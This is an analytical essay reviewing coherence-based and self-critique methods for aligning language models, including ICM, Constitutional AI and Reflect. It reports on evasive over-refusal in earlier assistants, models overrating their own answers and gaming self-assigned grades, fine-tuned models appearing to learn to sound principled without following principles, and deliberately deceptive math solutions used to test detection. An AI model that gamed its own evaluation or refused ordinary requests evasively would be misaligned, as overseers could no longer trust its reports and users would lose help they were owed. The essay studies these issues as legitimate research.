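Qiu and colleagues explain coherence with an example about sauces for burgers and fries. The version below keeps their probabilities but replaces the sauces with two invented moral questions. The first is whether a doctor may hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient, and the second is whether someone may pretend to like a present. Each question has three possible answers, and the table shows the prior model's joint probability for each pair of answers.

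| | Diagnosis: never | Diagnosis: only if the patient asked not to know | Diagnosis: only if the news would endanger her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present: never | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Present: only to be kind | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Present: only to avoid a quarrel | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

A strict outlook, which forbids deception in both cases, has 30% of the probability. The other 70% is divided evenly among four outlooks that permit some deception, one for each combination of exceptions. "Never" is therefore the least common answer to each question, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. The coherence objective still selects "never" for both questions. That pair scores log₂ 0.3 + log₂ 1 = −1.74, where the second term is log₂ 1 because answering "never" to one question guarantees the same answer to the other. Each permissive combination scores log₂ 0.35 + log₂ 0.5 = −2.51.

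The permissive outlooks lose because they split the probability between them, as similar candidates can split a vote. If both exceptions to each rule counted as a single answer, "sometimes", the permissive pair would have a joint probability of 0.7 and would win. The outcome therefore depends on how finely the answers are divided. This is harder to control in free text, where paraphrases also split the probability. Qiu and colleagues reply that a good prior model gives similar probabilities to answers with the same meaning, but that does not add those probabilities together.

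If β is 4, each probability is raised to the fourth power, so 0.3 becomes 0.0081 and 0.175 becomes about 0.00094. After rescaling, the strict outlook's share rises from 30% to 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 4 × 0.00094), or about 68%, and each permissive combination's share falls from 17.5% to about 8%. The chance that two randomly drawn answer sets match rises from 21% to 49%. As β increases further, the strict outlook's share approaches 100%. This is diversity collapse, and it happens without any new argument or information about deception.

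The starting point can also matter in this illustration. With the zeros in the table, a sampler that begins with a permissive pair can never reach the strict one, because it would have to pass through a mixed pair, which has zero probability. Suppose each zero is instead 0.001, and each 0.175 is 0.174 to compensate. From a permissive pair, a redraw now produces "never" about once in 350 attempts if β is 1, but only about once in 1.8 billion if β is 4. The proof of convergence still holds, but two runs of any practical length could settle on opposite outlooks because they began with different pairs.

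### What the theorem proves

The central theorem in Qiu and colleagues' paper is about learning from a limited number of correct labels. A developer has N labelled questions and wants a set of answers that will also be right on the unlabelled ones. If she considers only how well a set fits the labels, she may choose one that matches them by luck. So she subtracts a penalty for complexity and maximises

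training accuracy − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the set under the prior model, and δ is the risk she accepts that the guarantee fails. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set's accuracy on the labelled questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most this penalty.

A prior model is therefore useful to the extent that it gives the correct answers a short description. Suppose the developer has 10,000 labelled questions and sets δ at 0.05. If the correct answers take 1,000 bits to describe, the method guarantees at least 37% accuracy. If a better prior model describes them in 500 bits, the guarantee rises to 55%.

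Theorem 5.5 generalizes this point. Qiu and colleagues assume that the correct answers come from a data-generating process, a probability distribution over sets of answers. They derive a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when the prior model is closest to that process. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from one distribution using a code designed for another. They consider a pretrained language model the best prior model obtainable in practice because it has learned from the largest available sample of human writing.

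The paper acknowledges that this establishes little. The theorem assumes a very small δ, so it concerns the worst outcomes. Raising a guaranteed minimum does not necessarily raise accuracy itself, and a method with the best worst case can still do worse than others on ordinary problems. The paper does not compare coherence with other penalties, and it names that comparison as the most important next step.

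A more serious limit for the training loops is that the theorem requires labels. As N shrinks, the penalty grows until the theorem guarantees nothing, and a loop that learns only from a model's own answers has no labels. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the labels enter indirectly through the prior model, which learned them in pretraining, and that optimising coherence alone can then be equivalent to optimising accuracy with the penalty. But they state this as a conjecture, and their heuristic argument for it relies on two approximations they do not prove.

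### Coherent but false answers

Optimising coherence might lead a model to a conspiracy theory, since conspiracy theories can be highly consistent. This is a version of the objection from bad starting judgments. Qiu and colleagues at first reject it outright. Coherence is relative to a prior model that has learned from an enormous amount of text, and most consistent falsehoods score badly because they contradict that text. They expect stronger reasoning models to detect contradictions that the text does not make obvious. They add that incoherence has almost always exposed the ideologies now recognised as wrong, such as the moral defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights.

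The claim about conspiracy theories is reasonable, at least for theories that most writers reject. The historical example is weaker. Qiu and colleagues describe universal rights as a new observation from outside, whereas a sampler works with a fixed prior model. A defender of slavery could also remove the contradiction by denying that rights are universal, as many did. Which way of removing it is more coherent depends on the prior model, and one trained only on the published writing of a slave-owning society might well give the denial a higher score.

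Later in the same appendix, Qiu and colleagues require the true set of answers to be more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior model, and concede that otherwise the process may converge to a coherent but false equilibrium. Even this condition seems too weak for a procedure that seeks the most coherent set, because the true set could be more coherent than average and still less coherent than a particular false one.

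It is also unclear what accuracy would mean for moral questions. Qiu and colleagues define it as the chance that an answer to a random question matches the answer in a set drawn from the data-generating process. In arithmetic every correct set contains the same answers, so this is the chance of being right. For moral questions, one could take the process to be the population whose judgments the model learned, so that accuracy is the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person. By that measure the strict outlook in the illustration is 30% accurate and every permissive combination is 35% accurate, so coherence selects the least accurate of the five. The strict outlook has the best chance of agreeing with a single person on both questions, 30% against 17.5%, but accuracy is defined over one question at a time.

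Alternatively, one could assume that the process generates the morally correct answers. The theorem would then favour whichever prior model is closest to moral truth. But nobody can measure that distance without knowing the correct answers. A pretrained model's closeness to human writing is evidence that it is close to moral truth only if the writers were mostly right. Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers who care about value alignment could use an already aligned model as the prior. Training for coherence would then extend that model's values to more questions, and any correction of those values would count as an improbable answer.

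### Tests on mathematics and deception

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. In the main one, they ran the procedure on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using a small Llama model with one billion parameters. Each run covered 100 problems over 40 rounds. In each round of the best-performing version, they kept a random quarter of the current answers as examples in the prompt and had the model generate the rest again. The model's parameters did not change, so any improvement came from the examples.

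Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy on these problems rose from 24.86% at the start to 35.58% at the end. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.90%, and that round came about halfway through on average. Identifying the best round requires the correct answers, so 35.58% is the fairer measure of what the procedure achieves without labels.

Qiu and colleagues describe a second set of runs as using the same set-up, but the results were quite different. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 44.9% on the problems the sampler used as examples, and from 30.5% to 38.1% on 200 problems it never used. The second increase is good evidence that the model had not just adapted to one list of problems. The model may still have gained no new ability. Meta reports a score of 44.4% for the same model with different prompting, so the procedure may have done little more than a better prompt would.

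These results depended on how new answers were sampled as well as on coherence. In early runs, Qiu and colleagues found that some samplers collapsed onto a narrow range of highly coherent but poor answers. They therefore drew half of the new answers from the current examples and half from the starting context. This kept the process tied to its starting point, as a faithfulness term would, and made collapse less common.

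Another experiment tested coherence as a way of detecting deception. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored them one at a time and gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. Qiu and colleagues then grouped solutions to about five related problems and measured how much the probability of each group rose when the weak model scored the solutions together rather than separately. By this measure, the honest solutions scored higher. A false solution can seem plausible alone, but related solutions may contain facts that show it is wrong.

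Qiu and colleagues conclude that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. Their evidence does not support such a strong claim, because the deception was artificial and the subject was mathematics, where errors eventually lead to contradictions. In ethics, several different outlooks can each be plausible across many contexts.

They also compared three types of Qwen3 model as the prior model: pretrained only, further trained on human preferences, and further trained to reason about problems with checkable answers. They used each type to measure the coherence of eight language models' answers to open-ended research questions, then correlated coherence with the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. As the prior model grew, the link between coherence and rating strengthened most for the pretrained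 models and least for the preference-trained ones. Eight models are a small sample, and votes measure popularity as well as truth. But if the result holds, it is a problem for using coherence to improve a model's values, because developers instil values largely through preference training, which made coherence a worse guide to quality.

### Too much coherence

After many rounds of sampling, some answers read unnaturally to people but still score well on automated tests. Qiu and colleagues discuss this as over-optimisation, in which optimising a measure too far makes it stop tracking what it was meant to measure. One cause is a small mismatch between the developers' aims and what the prior model makes probable. According to Qiu and colleagues' analysis, this mismatch does little damage to accuracy but can do unlimited damage to alignment if developers instilled their values in the prior model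 only as a slight bias, because optimisation may remove that bias entirely.

The other cause is too many questions from one narrow area, so that the answers' consistency with each other outweighs the evidence the model learned in pretraining. Qiu and colleagues accept that this can ruin accuracy but hold that it cannot harm alignment, because they think the optimisation itself embodies alignment. That assumes the most coherent answers are also the aligned ones, which a critic would not accept.

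In the clearest example of excess, which involves no errors, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions, such as how photosynthesis works, and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. They then ran 2,048 rounds of sampling. The scientific answers drifted towards the emotional style, while the emotional answers hardly changed. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The two kinds of question call for different styles, but a single style is easier to predict, and the smaller group's style prevailed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up where the effect was most visible, and that two others showed the same tendency less consistently.

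They recommend stopping the sampler earlier, using fewer questions or lowering β. These remedies only work if someone can measure the desired property and notice when it starts to decline. In mathematics, that means checking some answers. To do the same for moral questions, developers would need an outside standard of validity, and the loop was attractive because it seemed not to need one.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

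The best-known practical method in this family is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed mainly at Anthropic. It assigns labels, such as "true" and "false", to a list of claims and then fine-tunes the model on the labels. ICM seeks the set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

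The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the pretrained model could infer each label yᵢ for its claim xᵢ from the other labelled claims. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be correct. The weight α is usually between 20 and 50.

The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the most probable label under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still keep the change, with a probability that is lower for larger drops and later steps. Accepting some drops early on helps the search escape a poor set of labels. The search can also relabel claims it has already labeled.

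Qiu and colleagues note that mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence. Coherence predicts each answer only from those before it, whereas mutual predictability uses all the others. They relate this difference to a philosophical dispute over whether mutual support is circular. The difference can be large when there are few questions. Suppose the strict outlook on deception had only 1% of the probability and each permissive combination had 24.75%. Coherence would now select a permissive combination. Mutual predictability would still select the strict outlook, because each strict answer is certain given the other, whereas each permissive answer has a probability of only one half given the other. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree more closely when there are many questions and a few extra answers hardly change the predictions.

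Wen and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem, in which all the labels are the same and a model can therefore predict them perfectly. When the researchers removed the rules against contradiction, the search almost always ended with identical labels on one task, but rarely on another.

With the rules in place, the results were impressive. The table compares models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with models fine-tuned on existing ones.

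| Task | Existing labels | Accuracy with existing labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | One person's judgment for each pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

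ICM almost matched training on correct answers. On the blog posts it was far more accurate than human judges, who were right about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues were so suspicious of the results that they repeated the work with the correct labels deleted from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. ICM's accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong, because the search corrected them as it went along.

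Comparing responses is the task closest to ethics, and the standard there was a majority vote of four people. ICM's advantage therefore means that its labels led to better predictions of majority opinion than one person's judgments did. This is useful where the majority is a good guide, but it isn't evidence about questions where the majority is mistaken or people reasonably disagree.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs of responses, and compared it with an assistant trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored equally well on average, but the ICM version scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic model built to evaluate assistants, so the safety result shows agreement with that model's standards.

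One check by Wen and colleagues bears on whether such a loop amplifies a model's errors. They made a second set of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed mistakes, and these labels worked less well in every test. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern that fits that understanding. This helped on most of these tasks, but if the model's understanding of a moral concept were biased, the labels would presumably be biased too.

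To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When ICM labeled which of two poems was better, it matched this person's preferences no more often than chance. ICM can only bring out concepts that are salient, or prominent in the pretrained model's understanding of the task, and nothing in ordinary ideas about poetry singles out the sun. It would also fail to bring out a moral consideration that few writers had noticed. Such considerations often lead people to revise an equilibrium, as the altruistic bystander led Thomson to do.

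ICM would therefore need people to supply anything the model does not already treat as important. Wen and colleagues propose combining it with a constitution. People would write the principles, ICM would label which of two responses follows them better, and people would check that the model had interpreted the principles as intended.

### Stress tests in 2026

In the poem test, the model lacked the concept the researchers wanted. A model may also contain the right concept while another is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), working with one of ICM's developers, tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In place of ICM, they used a related method that needs less compute, in which a model labels some examples and then relabels them several times, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Shrivastava,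 Qi and colleagues had compared simple methods like this with ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, and Canavan and colleagues report that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. *Three Concrete Challenges* also tested methods that search a model's internal activity for a direction corresponding to truth.

One test added a sentence to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two, so the loss seemed to depend on how prominent the distraction was.

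A test on political statements is more worrying for moral uses. Each statement had one label for whether it was factually correct and an unrelated label for its political leaning. Canavan and colleagues asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method, including the relative of ICM, produced labels that agreed better with political leaning. Those labels may still have been coherent. If a developer asked which of two policies was more just, a coherent set of labels might also follow party lines, and she would have no answer key to check them against.

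Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with normative political claims, both typically liberal and typically conservative. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics, since the political claims have no agreed answer. They measured what share of the overall spread in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean that the method scored both equally confidently. Several methods judged the mathematics well, but no method that worked without labels for the task reached 60%, which means these methods scored the political claims almost as confidently as the mathematics.

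Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and some methods may have responded to the difference in style between the two sources. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so the full ICM procedure might do better. Combining several methods sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people will most want to use these methods where they have no labels to test them with.

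## Experiments with self-critique and revision

A constitution gives a model principles to check its answers against, in addition to its other answers. In a self-critique loop, the model has to notice where an answer departs from those principles and correct it. Experiments since 2022 suggest that models do this well when the violation is obvious, but much less well when finding the fault requires the same judgment that produced it.

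### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed the critique and revision loop to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They explain that crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier assistant for evasive answers, so it often refused to discuss anything controversial. They wanted a model that would decline a harmful request and explain why. They also thought outsiders could inspect a short list of principles more easily than tens of thousands of human labels.

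Bai and colleagues started with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless. In one example, they asked it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an app. They then asked it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replied that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble. The researchers then paired the original question with the new answer as a training example, leaving out the first answer and the critique.

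Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each revision. The model revised its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times. Another model had generated most of the prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the model that had written the revisions, on the revisions from all four rounds mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and the model becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one, compared them using a randomly drawn principle and gave each a probability of being the better answer. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues used these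 judgments, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, to train a preference model, which then scored the fine-tuned model's answers. Since a separate model made the judgments, the rankings were the fine-tuned model's own only in a loose sense. The standard for helpfulness still came from people.

Crowdworkers compared the finished model with others in open-ended conversations and rated it significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues also report that it was virtually never evasive. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, while the older human labels probably rewarded evasion.

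### What the critiques contributed

Bai and colleagues also tested the parts of the loop separately. They scored the revisions with a preference model from outside the loop, trained only on human judgments. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later improvements were harder to notice when reading the text. Bai and colleagues warn that these scores become less reliable at high values, which is where the later revisions scored.

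They then skipped the critique and asked the model to revise its answer directly. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the instruction to remove harmful content.

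Rechnitzer requires a plausible reason for giving up a judgment, and a model would seem to give that reason in its critique. But if a large model makes much the same revision without a critique, the critique is weak evidence of why the answer changed. Bai and colleagues kept critiques in their main experiments because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it find subtler harms.

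Models trained with too much reinforcement learning responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurance to most of their answers. For example, a model asked whether white people are superior to other races condemned the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The preference model rewarded condemnation and reassurance, and training increased both past the point where they improved the answer.

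Bai and colleagues responded partly by rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers. They traced judgments they could not accept back to the principles, which they then changed, a step that a self-critique loop lacks on its own. Their 2022 experiments therefore involved something like mutual adjustment, but the researchers, rather than the model, adjusted the principles.

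Bai and colleagues also restricted the feedback model's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that even a near-certain choice counted as only a slight preference. Without this limit, the model gave its choice a probability close to 100% when it reasoned step by step before answering, and models trained on those probabilities gave more extreme responses.

Later researchers have changed much of this design. Many now skip the separate preference model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Some give the model a whole constitution at once instead of one principle at a time, or have it criticise its drafts while answering users as well as during training. Researchers have also used the method for purposes other than preventing harm. In 2025, *Open Character Training* used it to shape an assistant's persona.

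### Critics that share the fault

The wifi example is easy because almost any model can recognise that the draft is harmful once someone asks. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied tasks where the fault is harder to see. Six models translated sentences, wrote texts that had to include certain words, and solved mathematics problems. Each model criticised and revised its own work for up to ten rounds, and kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. Xu and colleagues define a model's self-bias over n answers as

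Bias = (1/n) · Σ (the model's score for answer i − the true score for answer i)

One study measured models' bias when they revise their own translations. A positive bias means that the model overrates its own work. The researchers used a scale from 0, for a perfect translation, down to −25. For most translations, they estimated the true score with an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference version. A graduate student also scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after ten rounds of revision. Over those rounds, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations.

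In one example, the source sentence reported that a research team had mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as a claim about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both GPT-4 and the human rater scored at −11. Two revisions changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "added" to "elaborated". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now scored the translation as perfect.

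GPT-4 could repair the sentence when something else located the mistakes. Xu and colleagues gave it feedback from a program that had access to the correct translation and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. In two rounds, the human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 could already write a good translation, but its own criticism did not show it what to fix.

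The self-critique did improve fluency and helped with some visible faults. On the writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required word rose from about 2% initially to about 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. Missing words are easy to check for, but a model that has misunderstood a sentence will also judge its mistranslation to be correct. A moral prejudice may be more like the mistranslation, because a model that has absorbed it will tend to judge the prejudiced answer reasonable when it rereads it.

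Xu and colleagues also found that a model can overrate its work more when it chooses among its own answers, as it does in the ranking stage of many training loops. The smallest Llama 2 model overrated its translations by 8.75 points when it produced one for each sentence, and by 20.9 points when it chose from 32. Choosing the answer with the highest self-assigned score favours answers that the model overrates, so choosing from more answers can make the problem worse. The bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model stopped growing after the fifth round of revision, while that of the smaller versions continued to rise.

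### Correct answers revised into wrong ones

A critic can also object to a correct answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer questions, review their answers and then answer again. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

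| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two reviews | CommonSenseQA, first answer | CommonSenseQA, after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains with the same method, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 84.3% on the mathematics questions and 89.7% on the everyday ones. Without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 changed more mathematics answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues conclude that models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suspect that asking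 a model to review its answer can itself push it towards a different one, particularly when the wrong options seem relevant to the question.

Having several copies of a model criticise one another did little better. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each mathematics problem and reached 83.2% accuracy after producing six responses in total. A majority vote among six independent responses reached 85.3%. A second round of debate brought the total to nine responses and scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Huang and colleagues think debate helps mostly by making a model's answers consistent, which voting does more effectively.

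They also found that some reported gains came from giving the model better instructions during the critique than at the start. One task required the model to write a text that included a list of concepts. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and only 75.1% after correcting itself. The same objection could apply to Constitutional AI, since the model in the wifi example received an instruction to avoid harm only after it had recommended the app. A fair test of self-critique would give the model its principles before it writes the draft.

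These results are for models from 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo lost much less accuracy than Llama 2. Models have improved a lot since then, so the size of the losses is probably a poor guide to current systems. The underlying tendency also appears in more recent work. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Africa and Ting in which models' own grades determined their rewards, and the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. It also cites evidence that models used as evaluators favour their own outputs, including outputs that were wrong.

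### A small model's bad habit

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tested the full training loop on Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's 2022 model. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then had it criticise and revise its answers to harmful questions using Anthropic's published principles, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the results. In the second stage, GPT-4o, a stronger model, ranked pairs of answers rather than the model itself doing so.

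The trained model gave harmful answers to 42% of a set of adversarial requests, down from 71%. Its score on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that drop came from the second turn of each conversation, where the score fell by one point, compared with about 0.2 in the first.

Zhang also found that some answers no longer ended properly. In one case, the model kept thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many revised answers contained repeated emojis. The model learned repetition from its own revisions and extended it from emojis to whole sentences.

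Zhang calls this model collapse, which usually means that a model deteriorates from training on generated data. It shows how a self-critique loop can amplify a fault. The critic's principles were about harm, and a row of emojis is harmless, so the habit passed every check and entered the training data. A moral fault that no principle covers could spread in the same way, and it might be much harder to notice than repeated goodbyes.

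Zhang infers that self-improvement appears only in larger models. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Zhang tested only one size of model, did not report how often answers collapsed, and did not try removing the emojis. Zhang recommends having a more capable model clean the revisions before training.

### Critique without training

In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model critique its drafts when answering a user instead of during training. The model received the whole constitution before it wrote its draft, which avoided the unfair comparison that Huang and colleagues had identified. It then rated the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating was below 3, it critiqued and revised the draft. Otherwise, it kept the draft.

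In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect his family. The draft explains how to buy one legally in the United States. The model rates it 2 for considering different cultural perspectives, so it revises the answer to acknowledge that some communities see guns as part of their tradition while others want stricter controls.

Bell and colleagues deliberately chose principles that developers had probably not trained these models to follow, such as avoiding a human-centred outlook or including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. They tested one constitution of 12 principles and another of 10, each on 500 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The table shows how often answers violated a principle, averaged over the principles in each constitution.

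| Model | 12 principles: draft | 12 principles: final answer | 10 principles: draft | 10 principles: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

GPT-4.1 judged the answers and agreed with human raters about whether an answer violated a principle 81% of the time for one constitution and 89% for the other, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. The results are good evidence that critique adds something beyond stating the principles in advance. Bell and colleagues suggest that models are better at recognising a violation than at avoiding it. This seems plausible for a principle such as including a historical parallel, since the model can check whether the answer contains one.

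The benefit was much smaller when the model already followed the principles. For a constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4.1 Mini's violation rate was about 0.27% before critique and 0.20% after it. A method that revised answers repeatedly produced rates between 0.5% and 0.6%. These differences are tiny, but they fit Huang and colleagues' finding that criticism can damage answers that had little wrong with them.

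Bell and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 of its revised answers and tested it without showing it the constitution. Its average rating for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. By this measure, training on a single round of self-critique gave the model almost all the improvement that the critique procedure could achieve.

But when Bell and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models through the critique procedure again, the final answers could be worse than the original model's. They suggest that the models had learned to sound as if they were following the principles, for example by naming them, without always following them. The self-evaluation then failed to flag the answers. They give no figures for this, and other explanations are possible. If this explanation is right, the loop would make few further changes because the model had learned to satisfy its own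 critic.

### Training a model to criticise

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, by most of the same researchers, describes an attempt to train the critique itself, in two phases, using five models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the first phase, the models learned to write a draft, a critique and a revision by imitating examples. The models being trained wrote the drafts for these examples, and the larger GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions. Each example came with between 8 and 15 principles, drawn at random from 125 that members of the public had helped to supply, so a model could not do well by memorising one constitution.

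The second phase was reinforcement learning with another model as judge. The judge compared each revision with the model's own draft and rewarded improvements. This reward alone would have encouraged the model to write bad drafts that were easy to improve, so the judge also compared the draft with one from the untrained model and penalised the trained model if its draft was worse. This second comparison works much like a faithfulness score.

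The researchers tested the models on 16 principles they had kept out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of answers and chose the one that followed the principles better. It chose the trained models' answers over those of untrained models with the same constitution in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. The range was 66.8% to 86.9% against untrained models using the step-by-step Reflect procedure. Results varied more in medicine and finance, and in finance one trained model did no better than its untrained version.

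A majority of human raters also preferred the trained model's answers in about 85% of the cases they saw, compared with 91% for Claude. All the answers they rated came from one of the most improved models, so the 85% figure may not hold for the others.

Some of the gain came from the trained models revising more often. On these deliberately difficult prompts, they revised over 90% of their drafts. When the researchers counted only cases where both methods had revised, the smallest Olmo model's win rate against the Reflect procedure fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, which is not clearly better than chance. The Tulu model's win rate fell only from 86.9% to 82.9%. The training therefore improved the quality of revision in some models, but it may mainly have made others revise more often.

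The most relevant experiment for a self-critique loop replaced the stronger judge in the second phase with the untrained Tulu model. After the first phase alone, Tulu beat the Reflect procedure in 64.4% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning with its own earlier version as judge raised this to 79.7%, while the stronger judge raised it to 86.9%. So a model's own judgments can produce about two thirds of the improvement that a better judge produces, at least after the model has learned from GPT-4.1's critiques. Claude assessed the results, so the improvement can't be explained by Tulu merely learning to give itself higher marks.

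The paper also reports that the method beat a version of Constitutional AI, trained from the same small Olmo model, in about 77% of comparisons on the unseen principles. Constitutional AI trains on one fixed set of principles, so this comparison partly tested something it does not teach. A better score on any of these tests shows only that the answers follow the supplied constitution more closely, not that the constitution is a good one.

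The researchers used a bad constitution to test what happens when principles conflict with a model's existing values. They gave models instructions meant to produce biased answers to ambiguous questions about social groups. On a scale where zero means no bias, the untrained model's score rose to 0.302, while the trained model's was −0.006. The trained model apparently used reflection to resist the instructions.

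### Changing the principles

Several methods work in the other direction, from judgments to principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) takes a set of choices between answers and looks for a short list of principles that would explain them. A model then tests the list by trying to reproduce the original choices from it. The search for principles closely resembles Thomson's attempt to account for her verdicts. *ConstitutionMaker* (2023) similarly turns a user's feedback on a chatbot's answers into principles, which the chatbot follows in its next answers.

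A constitution may also contain more principles than it needs. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to select 15 of 58 candidate principles and reported that the smaller set was effective. The selection aimed at something like systematicity, since fewer principles achieved the same result.

A developer could alternate these methods with Constitutional AI. She would infer principles from a set of judgments, train the model on them, collect its new judgments and infer principles again. This would include both of Rechnitzer's steps. But after the first round of training, the model's judgments would largely reflect the principles it had just learned, so the next list would probably repeat the last one. The principles would be stable, but they would not have been tested. To find out whether a principle is wrong, the developer would need judgments that the training had not shaped, perhaps from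 people or from models trained on different constitutions.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* argues that a model that can follow a new constitution without retraining lets developers and communities try out principles quickly, and that this supports "the pursuit of participatory governance and reflective equilibrium in alignment". On this view, the model helps people see what their principles imply, but people decide what to revise.

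### When to believe a criticism

All these loops need a rule for what happens when a model objects to its own answer. Agolli's paper challenges the obvious rule, that the model should change its answer. It uses the idea of epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it.

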